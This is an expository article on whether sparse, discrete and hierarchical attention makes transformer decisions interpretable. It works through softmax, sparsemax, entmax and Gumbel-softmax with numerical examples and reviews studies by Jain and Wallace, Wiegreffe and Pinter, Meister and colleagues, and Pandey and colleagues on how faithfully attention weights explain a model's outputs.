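# Interpretability of discrete and hierarchical attention in transformer models

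## How attention is made discrete or hierarchical, and what traceable means

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, by repeatedly passing information between positions in the sequence. Attention is the component that determines how much information each position takes from every other position, using explicit numbers called attention weights. Most of today's large language models are transformers, and people who want to know how a model reached an answer have often started with its attention weights, because they look like a record of which words influenced the answer.

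In standard attention every weight is above zero, so each position takes in some information from every position available to it. Researchers have built many variants that select a few positions and ignore the rest, or that make attention follow a tree of phrases or blocks. They do this to save computation, and also in the hope that decisions become traceable, meaning that a person can follow a decision from the input tokens to the output and check each step. A faithful explanation reflects what the model computed, while a merely plausible one looks sensible to a human reader.

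### Queries, keys, values and the residual stream

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 37,000 for English and German. The base model then turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers.

To compute attention, the network multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what sort of information is relevant at the reading position, the key encodes what sort is available at a position that might be read, and the value carries the information itself. The score s for reading position i and candidate position j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by the square root of their length d. (Without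 that division the scores of long vectors grow large and the training signal shrinks.) Softmax then turns the scores into weights w, and the output at position i is the weighted sum of the values. Written out per token, as in the monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026):

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

In soft attention, every permitted token gets some weight, however low its score, because the weights are computed with an exponential, which is always positive. Models that generate text from left to right set the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero and prevents attention to them.

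Each attention head has its own query, key and value matrices. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues runs eight heads in parallel in each layer and combines their outputs. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Six such layers make up the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence.

Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the vector already at a position, so that x becomes x + Sublayer(x). In the original design, a rescaling step follows. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. By the fifth layer, the vector at the position of "cake" contains what earlier layers have added, and it may hold a good deal of information about the rest of the sentence.

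An attention edge is one connection in one head, from a reading position to a position it reads. For a sentence of 20 tokens, each encoder head has 400 edges, and the encoder's 48 heads have 19,200, all with weights above zero. If every head read exactly one token per position, 960 would remain. People wanted fewer connections because a person could at least list that many, but the list would still leave out what the value vectors contain, what the feed-forward networks do with them, and why a particular token scored highest.

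Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability only as a possible side benefit. They showed attention patterns from their model and wrote that the behavior of many heads seemed related to the syntax and meaning of the sentence.

### From soft weights to hard choices

Suppose an attention head reads from three tokens with scores 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15, so even the lowest-scoring token gets roughly a seventh of the total.

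In *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, Martins and Astudillo (2016) proposed sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax treats the list of scores as a point in space and returns the nearest point in the probability simplex, the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. For three tokens, the simplex is a triangle, and the nearest point often lies on an edge or at a corner, where one or more weights are zero. To compute the weights, the algorithm subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. It finds the threshold by sorting the scores from largest to smallest and taking the largest k for which 1 plus k times the k-th score exceeds the sum of the top k scores. For scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2, k is 2, because 1 + 2 × 1.0 is more than 2.5, but 1 + 3 × 0.2 is less than 2.7. The threshold is then (1.5 + 1.0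 − 1) / 2 = 0.75, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

Softmax and sparsemax turn out to be two members of one family. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, call it entmax and control it with a number α. Each rule in the family picks the weights p that maximise the sum of weight times score plus an entropy term, which rewards spreading the weight out; α sets the kind of entropy. For α above 1 the solution has the form

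pᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

where zᵢ is the score and τ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. At α = 2 this is sparsemax, and as α falls towards 1 it approaches softmax. With α = 1.5 the three example scores give about 0.66, 0.32 and 0.03, so a rule that permits zeros need not produce any. The third score would have to drop below roughly −0.14 before its weight vanished. As *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) puts the point, the pattern of zeros depends on the input, and a larger α makes zeros more likely. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) brought entmax into the transformer and let training set α as well.

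Peters and colleagues argued that sparse weights make the alignment between source and output easier to interpret without reducing accuracy. Their results on word inflection (such as turning "draw" into "drawn") are a little more mixed. With a softmax output layer and the larger training set, accuracy fell from 93.15 percent with softmax attention to 90.98 percent with sparsemax attention. With a 1.5-entmax output layer, the accuracies for softmax, 1.5-entmax and sparsemax attention were within half a point of one another.

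Top-k selection is a cruder method that keeps the k highest scores, discards the others and applies softmax to those it kept. With k = 2, the weights in the example are 0.62, 0.38 and 0. The number of tokens kept is fixed in advance, whereas under sparsemax it varies with the scores. Hard attention puts all the weight on one token, usually the highest-scoring one. Theorists distinguish versions of hard attention by how they break ties, which affects what the model can compute.

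| Rule | Weights for scores 1.5, 1.0, 0.2 (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.53, 0.32, 0.15 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.66, 0.32, 0.03 |
| Top-2 selection, then softmax | 0.62, 0.38, 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| Hard attention | 1, 0, 0 |

An on/off gate is a number, either 0 or 1, that multiplies a head or a single attention edge. Gates don't have to share a fixed total, so any number of them can be open at once. The model can learn the gates during training along with its other parameters, usually with a penalty on open gates that pushes it to open fewer.

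Discrete attention covers hard attention and on/off gates, which either keep or drop a token or connection. Sparsemax attention is sparse but not discrete. Given three tokens, for example, it can drop one and still blend the other two in a ratio of three to one. Top-k selection falls between discrete and sparse attention because it keeps only k tokens but gives them soft weights.

### Training through an all-or-nothing choice

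Neural networks learn using gradients, which measure how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. The training procedure then moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation computes the gradients layer by layer, from the output backwards.

Hard attention blocks the gradient. If the second score in the example rises from 1.0 to 1.1, the weights remain 1, 0, 0. The error does not change, so the gradient is zero and training gets no signal that the second token might have been the better choice. The weights change only when the score passes 1.5, and then they jump. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2022) note in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* that only soft attention lets gradients flow. Sparsemax has a milder form of the same problem. The same increase in the second score shifts its weights smoothly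 to 0.70, 0.30 and 0, but a small increase in the third score changes nothing, because a token below the threshold receives no gradient.

A common way round the problem starts from softmax with a temperature T, which divides the scores before the exponential. In the example, T = 1 gives the usual weights, and T = 0.1 gives about 0.993, 0.007 and nearly 0. Lowering T gradually turns soft attention into hard attention while keeping it differentiable.

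Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, combined this with random sampling, so that training tries out different tokens and does not always follow the current favourite. The underlying fact is an old one. Take the log of each token's softmax probability, add independent noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and choose the largest result; each token then wins exactly as often as its probability prescribes. The choice is still all-or-nothing, so Jang and colleagues replaced it with a softmax at temperature T:

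yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/T)

Here πᵢ is the probability of token i and gᵢ is its noise. Adding the noise to the raw scores has the same effect. If the noise draws are −0.19, 1.03 and 0.37, the noisy scores are about 1.31, 2.03 and 0.57. The second token scores highest, as it will in about 32 percent of draws. The weights are 0.28, 0.58 and 0.14 at T = 1, and the second token's weight rises to 0.999 at T = 0.1. At both temperatures, a small change in any score changes the weights, so a gradient exists.

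At a high temperature, the gradients are steady, but the model trains on soft mixtures of tokens that it will not have at evaluation. Lowering the temperature brings the weights closer to a one-token choice but makes the gradients vary much more from one draw to the next. Jang and colleagues start high, lower the temperature during training to a small value above zero, and switch to true one-token choices for evaluation. They also describe a "straight-through" variant, in which the network uses the hard choice to compute its output and the soft weights to compute gradients. The gradients are therefore those of a slightly different function from the one the network computed.

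The main older alternative to Gumbel-softmax tries out choices and reinforces those that lowered the error. Its gradients are correct on average but very noisy. When Jang and colleagues trained networks with ten-way discrete hidden units to fill in the lower half of handwritten digits, the error was 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax and 73.1 with the older method. Those were small image models, so the result is weak evidence of how well a deep transformer trains when every head must make such choices.

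### Discrete and hierarchical are separate properties

Hierarchical attention uses a tree or nested blocks, such as words within phrases or sentences within a document, to restrict which positions can combine. Attention is discrete when its weights are all-or-nothing rather than soft, and a system can have either property without the other.

The hierarchical attention network, a 2016 text classifier that Serrano and Smith (2019) examined in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, uses attention that is hierarchical but entirely soft. It computes weights over the words in each sentence, forms a vector for each sentence, and then computes weights over the sentences. A word with weight 0.5 in a sentence with weight 0.2 has a nominal share of 0.1 in the document, and no word's share ever reaches zero. By contrast, a single hard-attention head that picks the best-scoring token from anywhere in a sentence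 is discrete but not hierarchical.

Papers often present discrete and hierarchical attention together. If a model with both is easier to follow than a plain transformer, either constraint could be responsible, and so could the smaller size that such models tend to have. The two constraints also have different drawbacks. Discrete choices make gradient-based training difficult. A tree may be wrong for the task and keep apart two tokens that need to interact.

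### Four meanings of "more interpretable"

Researchers who report that a form of attention is more interpretable may have tested any of four rather different things.

- The weights point at the inputs that matter. The test is to remove or alter inputs and see whether the output changes most for those with large weights.
- The weights match a known correct answer or a human parse. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount the finding of Clark and colleagues that certain heads link a verb to its direct object, as "baked" to "cake". A head can pass this test and have no effect on any output.
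- Fewer components explain a behaviour. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on some task. Researchers switch off everything outside the proposed circuit and check that the behaviour survives. A small circuit gives a person less to study, though each part of it may remain obscure.
- The whole model can be rewritten as a readable program. Here the check is to run the program and compare its outputs with those of the network.

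The program is the strictest standard because it leaves nothing in the model unexplained, and it is the only one that comes close to making every decision traceable. Sparse weights alone can meet the other standards. A well-known dispute in 2019 centred on confusion between weights that look right to a person and weights that drive the output.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

By 2019, researchers commonly highlighted the heavily weighted words in a sentence and offered them as the reason for the model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. None of their models was a transformer. Most had a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word in both directions, with one layer of soft attention on top.

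Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explained predictions, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changes when a word is deleted. They found weak agreement. Agreement between attention and gradient-based importance, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was about 0.37 for film reviews and 0.08 to 0.13 for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. It rose to about 0.65 on both datasets when they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processed each word separately.

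Their main experiment changed the attention weights and held the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction. They then searched, for each text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. For a large share of texts, they found weights close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the substitute weights favoured "was", but the prediction was the same. The exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic, where a few words in the record determine the answer. For them, changing the weights did change the output.

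Serrano and Smith tested the narrower claim that attention weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. They set weights to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the model's decision changed. In their hierarchical recurrent models, neither erasing the top-weighted sentence nor erasing a random one changed the decision for 84 to 90 percent of test documents, depending on the dataset. They then erased items one after another until the decision changed, ordering them either by weight or by a gradient-based ranking. For every model with an encoder, the gradient-based ranking needed fewer erasures than the weights at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without an encoder, the weights did about as well as gradients or better, which suggests that much of the problem arises because the encoder mixes information from other words into each word's vector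 before the attention layer.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had set weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A film review in the data averages 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights can be expected to produce the same output. They also found that making all weights equal lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by less than one point on two news datasets. The models hardly needed attention on those datasets, so changing the weights there proves little about whether attention explains a model's output.

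Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a complete second model, an adversarial one, to copy the first model's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though the adversarial weights differed less from the originals than the hand-set ones had. They compared the two sets of weights by freezing each in a much simpler classifier that processed every word in isolation. On film reviews, that classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. The pattern held on three of four datasets, but on the fourth, which concerned anaemia, the adversarial weights worked as well as the originals.

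This is good evidence that learned weights carry information about which words matter to the task. It is weaker evidence that the original model used those words to reach its decisions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their adversarial models should concern anyone who wants the "one true, faithful" explanation. They argue that attention provides an explanation, possibly one of several, and that its value depends on whether the reader needs a plausible explanation or a faithful one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both positions rest mainly on experiments, and cites later work finding that the answer depends on the task.

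In their critique of attention, Jain and Wallace suggested hard, sparse attention as a remedy, reasoning that if a model uses only a few selected inputs, those inputs are responsible for the output by construction. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists sparsity among the changes to attention that their critique inspired. Their argument is sound when the model selects from the raw words, but much weaker inside a transformer, where a selected position may already hold information from the whole sentence.

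Later work on language models has mostly kept the caution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the average attention weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed, and the weight on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal rather than a direct sign that the model used the information. Kadem and Zheng's review treats attention patterns as a partial signal, useful for forming hypotheses that researchers must then test by intervening, for example by setting a head's output to zero and measuring what the model can no longer do. They also note that silencing a head gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, so a drop in performance may come from the disruption and have little to do with the head's normal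 role.

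## Sparse attention in text classifiers

Peters and colleagues wrote that entmax attention improves interpretability "at no cost in accuracy", and *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* makes a similar claim for transformers. The reasoning is that if a model gives weight to only four words, a reader has only those four to consider. But this helps only if those words determined the output, which neither paper tested. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested this on small text classifiers and found no evidence that sparsity helps.

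### What the entmax papers measured

Peters and colleagues counted how many source tokens received attention weight when their models translated from German to English. The average was 24.25 with softmax, 5.55 with 1.5-entmax and 3.75 with sparsemax. They also showed the attention weights for one sentence, "But we start to see a change", as a mostly empty grid. Making only the attention sparser improved accuracy very slightly. When they used the same function for attention and for the output layer, 1.5-entmax beat softmax in all six translation directions. Sparsemax scored 1 to 1.7 points lower in four of them on BLEU, which rates overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. A shorter list of words is easier to read, but the count would be just as low if the model had put its weights on irrelevant words.

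*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* examines individual attention heads in a model with 144 of them across its encoder and decoder. Training sets a separate α between 1 and 2 for each head. The heads that attend to the previous token gave it a median weight of 93.5 percent in the softmax model and 95.9 percent with learned α. Some heads in the sparse models join up the pieces of a split word, such as "bal", "lo" and "ons". No softmax head scored above 80 percent on a measure of this behaviour, while the two best heads with learned α scored 88.5 and 89.8 percent.

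Another head links question words to the question mark. It also appeared in the softmax model, where it put an average weight of 98.5 percent on the question mark, and in the adaptive model it settled at α = 1.05, which is almost softmax. So at least one very readable head did not depend on sparsity. These measurements show that sparse heads often have crisper patterns, which makes them easier to label. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* acknowledges that its analysis focuses on head behaviour "rather than on explanations for predictions".

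### Measuring which tokens matter

Meister and colleagues reused three of Jain and Wallace's datasets, each with two possible labels: film reviews from IMDb, single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), and newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups). In each classifier, an encoder turned the tokens into vectors, one per position, and the classifier predicted the label from their attention-weighted sum. The encoder was either an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) or a transformer with two layers and one head per layer. Accuracy with standard attention ranged from 79 to 91 percent.

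They compared softmax with sparsemax, and also used sparsegen, a version of sparsemax with an adjustable degree of sparsity. For scores z, sparsegen picks the weights p that minimise

‖p − g(z)‖² − λ‖p‖²

where g is a function applied to the scores and λ is any number below 1. If g leaves the scores unchanged, the result is the same as dividing every score by 1 − λ and applying sparsemax. Scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2 then give weights of about 0.45, 0.35 and 0.19 at λ = −4, the sparsemax weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 at λ = 0, and 1, 0 and 0 at λ = 0.5.

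To find out which tokens mattered, Meister and colleagues used two measures. The gradient measure is the size of the change in the output ŷ for a tiny change in a token's input vector xᵢ. The leave-one-out measure is the change in the output when the token is missing altogether. Each is divided by its total over all tokens, so that the values are shares:

gradient importance = ‖∂ŷ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂ŷ/∂xₖ‖

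leave-one-out importance = |ŷ − ŷ₋ᵢ| / Σₖ |ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ|

The effect of deleting a word can differ from the output's sensitivity to it. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", deleting either word may change the output little because the other remains, even though the output is sensitive to both.

The gradient formula also works one step earlier. With the length of an internal vector in place of the output, it gives each token's share of influence on that vector. Meister and colleagues summarised these shares gᵢ with a normalised entropy, where n is the number of tokens:

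H = −Σᵢ gᵢ log gᵢ / log n

The value is 0 if a single token has all the influence on the vector and 1 if every token has the same influence.

### A sparse choice of mixed vectors

If each internal vector mainly reflected one token, a sparse choice of vectors would also be a sparse choice of tokens. The average entropies suggest otherwise:

| Dataset | LSTM, softmax | LSTM, sparsemax | Transformer, softmax | Transformer, sparsemax |
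|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| SST | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

In an IMDb review of average length (179 tokens), an entropy of 0.76 is equivalent to about 52 tokens having equal influence on a vector and the rest having none. An entropy of 0.72 is equivalent to about 42 tokens. The transformer on 20 Newsgroups mixes tokens much less, and its entropy of 0.48 is equivalent to about nine tokens in a 100-token post. That is still far from one token per vector, but Meister and colleagues' description of the entropies as "consistently high" is hard to justify for this model.

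They also suggest that sparse attention may make the encoder mix tokens more, but their table gives little support for this. Entropy was slightly lower with sparsemax in five of the six comparisons, and most of the differences were smaller than one standard deviation.

A small example shows why mixing matters. Suppose a classifier reads "not very good", and the encoder produces three internal vectors that are simple blends of the three words:

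| Internal vector at | Share of "not" | Share of "very" | Share of "good" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| "very" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| "good" | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

The word "not" makes up 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.375 of the weighted sum, the same share as "good", but a reader would dismiss it because its attention weight is zero. Hard attention would not help, because with all the weight on the vector at "good", the shares of "not" and "good" are both 0.4. Real encoders do not simply blend words, but they have the same problem, because a zero weight removes only the vector at a word's position, and information about the word has already spread into the other vectors.

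Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, a 12-layer transformer encoder. They used gradients on 408 examples, averaging 58 tokens each, to estimate how much each input token contributed to each vector in each layer. The median contribution of a token to the vector at its own position was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. In the first three layers, a token was always the largest contributor to its own vector, but in the last two, some other token contributed more in 30 percent of cases.

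Most last-layer vectors can still be matched to their original tokens, however. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover the original token from its last-layer vector, choosing among the tokens in the same text, and it succeeded for 93 percent of them. It is therefore reasonable to say that a late vector belongs to the word "cake", but a head that attends to that vector may also use information from other words. Most of that information came from nearby words, so a highlighted word may at least point to the right part of the sentence.

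Sparsity does help with another problem Brunner and colleagues identified. Each head in BERT produces an output built from 64 numbers, which, together with the rule that weights sum to one, gives 65 equations for the weights. A text of more than 65 tokens has more weights than equations, so infinitely many sets of soft weights produce the same output. Their proof relies on every softmax weight being above zero, so each can move up or down. A weight of exactly zero can only go up, and if all the weight is on one token, there may be no alternative set of weights. Sparse weights can therefore show more definitely which vectors a head used, but they are no better than soft weights at showing which words contributed to those vectors.

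Meister and colleagues found further signs of mixing when they repeated the 2019 adversarial experiments with their own models. Changing only the attention weights of the trained LSTM on IMDb cut its accuracy from about 90 to 76 percent, while a new model trained to have very different attention weights still reached 90 percent. Their explanation is that the new encoder moved the useful information to other positions, where attention could use it. If an encoder can do that, a vector's position is weak evidence of which word its information came from.

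### Does sparse attention agree less with importance?

Meister and colleagues expected sparsity to improve on the weak agreement between attention and importance that Jain and Wallace had found. On IMDb they increased λ step by step, and the agreement went down. They used Kendall's tau-b, which compares two rankings pair by pair and is 1 when they match. The full results for softmax and sparsemax are less uniform:

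| Model and dataset | Gradient: softmax, then sparsemax | Leave-one-out: softmax, then sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36, 0.31 | 0.31, 0.25 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.34 |
| LSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.17, 0.23 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67, 0.44 | 0.20, 0.21 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.30 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54, 0.47 | 0.05, 0.14 |

The gradient measure fell for all three transformers, by a large amount on IMDb. But the LSTM on SST improved considerably, and the leave-one-out results went up as often as they went down.

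Some of the fall may also come from the way tau-b treats ties. Suppose a text has ten tokens, three of them with non-zero weights, and the weights agree with importance as closely as possible. Of the 45 pairs of tokens, 21 are tied because both tokens have zero weight, and the other 24 are in the right order. The highest possible tau-b is therefore 24 / √(24 × 45), or about 0.73. In a 179-token review with 20 non-zero weights, it is about 0.46. Softmax weights have practically no ties, so their score can reach 1. A lower score under sparsemax is therefore weak evidence that attention has moved to the wrong tokens.

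Attention agreed much better with the importance of the internal vectors. For the LSTM on IMDb, agreement on the gradient measure rose from 0.77 with softmax to 0.98 with sparsemax. This is roughly to be expected by construction, since a vector with zero weight adds nothing to the sum. For the transformers, though, leave-one-out agreement with the internal vectors was never above 0.25, so even the more modest claim that sparse weights identify the important vectors depends on how one measures importance.

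Meister and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. Their tasks have only two labels, their hidden vectors have 128 dimensions, and their transformers have two layers. They also accept Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that importance measures do not definitively show what a model used. Their mixing result seems more solid than their other findings, because Brunner and colleagues saw strong mixing in a much larger model. The claim that sparsity makes attention less faithful rests mostly on one dataset and a measure that puts sparse weights at a disadvantage.

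### Guessing the output from the selected words

The main evidence for sparse attention comes from *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020), which Meister and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Martins had helped develop both sparsemax and entmax. The experiment treats an explanation as a message. A classifier labels a text, an explainer picks some words from it, and a "layperson" who sees only those words guesses which label the classifier chose. The layperson was first a simple linear model and later a human. The explanation succeeds if the guess matches the classifier's label, even if that label is wrong.

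For a recurrent classifier with softmax attention on IMDb, the linear model predicted the label correctly 67.3 percent of the time from ten random words, 86.3 percent from the ten words with the largest gradients, and 93.1 percent from the ten most attended words. The most attended words from classifiers with 1.5-entmax and sparsemax gave 93.3 percent, but Treviso and Martins warn that success rates are comparable only within one classifier.

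Human readers gave similar results. They guessed the label of an IMDb review correctly from its five most attended words in 89.25 percent of cases with softmax and 89.0 percent with sparsemax. When they saw every word with a non-zero sparsemax weight, about 13 per review, the rate was 87.75 percent. Attention was therefore clearly better than gradients at finding informative words, but it hardly mattered whether the attention was sparse. The practical advantage of sparsemax is that nobody has to decide in advance how many words to show.

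Treviso and Martins argue that sparse explanations are also more faithful by construction, because the zeros are part of the classifier's own computation. However, their classifiers were recurrent, so the zeros applied to vectors that already mixed information from several words. A correct guess also doesn't show that the classifier used the words. A reader who sees "waste" will guess that a film review is negative whatever the classifier did with that word. The best explainer for human readers on IMDb was a network separate from the classifier, which Treviso and Martins had trained together with a linear layperson. It had a success rate of 96.75 percent with fewer than three words per review.

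In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) later compared attention with words that people had highlighted as reasons for a label. They kept softmax but added a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights, which pushes the weight onto fewer words. They trained LSTM classifiers on restaurant reviews, posts that might contain hate speech, and pairs of sentences where the model decides whether the first implies the second.

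The penalty brought the weights only marginally closer to the human highlights, and too strong a penalty did harm. On the sentence-pair task, a strong penalty lowered the F-score from 0.815 to around 0.793. In one pair, the first sentence described two children lying on a rug with some wooden bricks, and the second was "Two children are on a rug". Attention settled on "with" in the first and "rug" in the second. The number of encoder layers mattered more than the penalty. Classifiers with three or five LSTM layers matched the highlights less well than those with one, whichever method Nguyen and colleagues used to improve the match. This tests plausibility, not faithfulness, but it fits the idea that deeper encoders make single positions harder to interpret.

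If mixing is the cause, one option is to limit it directly. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) proposes several ways to keep each internal vector close to its own word. One attaches the original word vector to the internal one, another penalizes the distance between the two, and a third trains the encoder to predict masked words alongside its main task. All of these act on the encoder and leave the attention function unchanged.

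### The lack of a right answer

Agreement with importance measures has turned out to be a poor test. *Sparse attention might be explanation* (Schouten, 2020) describes a student project that compared only the tokens with non-zero attention weights. For one type of attention, the weights agreed with the importance measures as strongly as the measures agreed with each other. Schouten later traced this result to a bug in the correlation code.

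Schouten was then among the researchers who questioned the whole approach. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared attention with five newer importance measures, using an LSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. One well-known measure, LIME, hides words at random and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Another, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients on the way from a blank text to the real one. For DistilBERT on IMDb, these two had a correlation of only 0.11. LIME's highest correlation was with attention, at 0.13. Measures built on the same method agreed better, at around 0.5.

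Neely and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using rank correlation to judge attention, and they name Meister and colleagues' study among those that rely on agreement between attention and importance measures. When the two rank the words of a film review differently, nobody knows the correct ranking, so the disagreement cannot show which is wrong. This objection applies to the falling correlation on IMDb but not to the evidence that internal vectors mix many tokens.

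## A test in which the right place to look is known

One way to test attention is to build a dataset in which the relevant part of each input is known in advance. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) did this with images in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, and found that a model can classify every example correctly while often giving the most weight to an irrelevant part of the input.

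The first test used a photo-captioning model that spreads its attention over 196 patches of a photograph as it writes each word. The dataset has boxes that mark where objects are. When the model wrote an object word such as "dog", its attention matched the object's box with an average score of 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. Twenty patches chosen at random scored 0.24. The attention clearly carried information about location, but a box is only a rough guide to the evidence the model uses, since it might recognise a dog by its head alone or by a lead outside the box.

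### The mosaic task

The main experiment avoids this problem. Each input is a mosaic of nine patches, which are small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. One patch, the foreground, shows a car, a plane or a bird, and it alone determines the label. The other eight, the background, come from the remaining seven classes. The foreground patch can be in any position, and the training data include the label but not the position. Pandey and colleagues made 40,000 mosaics and kept 10,000 for testing.

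The model consists of two networks. A focus network f scores each patch xⱼ separately, and softmax turns the nine scores into weights wⱼ. A classification network g then receives the weighted sum of the patches, which is a single blended image, and predicts the label:

prediction = softmax(g(Σⱼ wⱼ xⱼ))

Focus is correct when the foreground patch has the highest score of the nine. Random scores would achieve this in 11 percent of mosaics.

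### Accurate models that focus on the wrong patch

To see how focus and accuracy can differ, Pandey and colleagues replaced the pictures with points on a plane and trained small models on 200 mosaics of nine points. They found three ways for a model to reach 100 percent accuracy with only about 67 to 70 percent correct focus.

One is a process of elimination. Suppose there are three classes, and the focus network gives background points a score of 0, foreground points of classes 1 and 3 a score of 5, and foreground points of class 2 a score of −5. In a class 1 mosaic, the foreground point gets a weight of 148 / (148 + 8), or about 0.95, so the blend is close to that point. In a class 2 mosaic, its weight is less than 0.001, so the blend is almost exactly the average of the eight background points. The classifier therefore receives something like a class 1 point, a class 3 point or a background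 average. If it labels the background average as class 2, it is always right, but the focus is correct for only two of the three classes.

Those scores are invented for the example, but a trained model with two linear networks behaved much the same way. Other linear networks would have had perfect accuracy and perfect focus, but training did not find them.

The weights in this example are in a sense faithful, because the classifier did receive a blend of background points, and replacing the class 2 point with another background point would hardly change the prediction. The mistake is in the usual reading of attention, which assumes that the highlighted patch contains evidence for the label. Pandey and colleagues imagine a user learning that the model called an image a dog because of a patch of blue sky.

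Hard attention would not prevent this. The classifier would receive one background point instead of an average, and could still label it class 2. The choice of patch depends on all nine scores and can carry information that the chosen patch lacks. This qualifies Jain and Wallace's argument that selected inputs are responsible for the output by construction, even when those inputs are raw.

A model can also go wrong because its focus network is too simple. In another example, no straight line separates foreground from background, so a linear focus network cannot rank them all correctly. The classifier adapts to the distorted blends, and its error cancels out the focus network's error.

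The last problem arises when the classifier is too capable. With equal weights, each blend is one-ninth foreground, which is enough for a small nonlinear classifier to tell six classes apart. In this example, the classifier learned to do so before the focus network had learned where to focus. The focus network ended up giving more weight to background points for three of the six classes, although a very simple rule would have picked out the foreground every time.

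### What sparse and hard attention changed

Pandey and colleagues then returned to the CIFAR pictures and compared softmax with four alternatives. One keeps softmax but adds an entropy penalty, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Spherical softmax squares each score and divides by the sum of the squares. The other two are sparsemax and hard attention. Pandey and colleagues also tried blending the patches' features from the sixth layer of the focus network instead of their raw pixels.

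| Method | Raw patches: accuracy | Raw patches: correct focus | Sixth-layer features: accuracy | Sixth-layer features: correct focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 95.1 | 86.2 |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8 | 80.0 | 95.4 | 83.6 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 | 91.1 | 95.1 | 91.3 |
| Hard attention | 92.1 | 87.6 | 74.5 | 86.5 |

With raw patches, sparsemax improved focus by almost 12 percentage points without reducing accuracy. This is much better evidence for sparse attention than agreement with gradients, because the right place to look is known. But sparsity can't be the whole explanation. The entropy penalty reduced the average number of patches with a weight above 0.01 from 4.2 to 3.5, but focus did not improve. This penalty rewards the model for concentrating its weight, regardless of which patches receive it. Spherical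 softmax improved focus about as much as sparsemax did, even though the entropy of its weights was slightly higher than with ordinary softmax.

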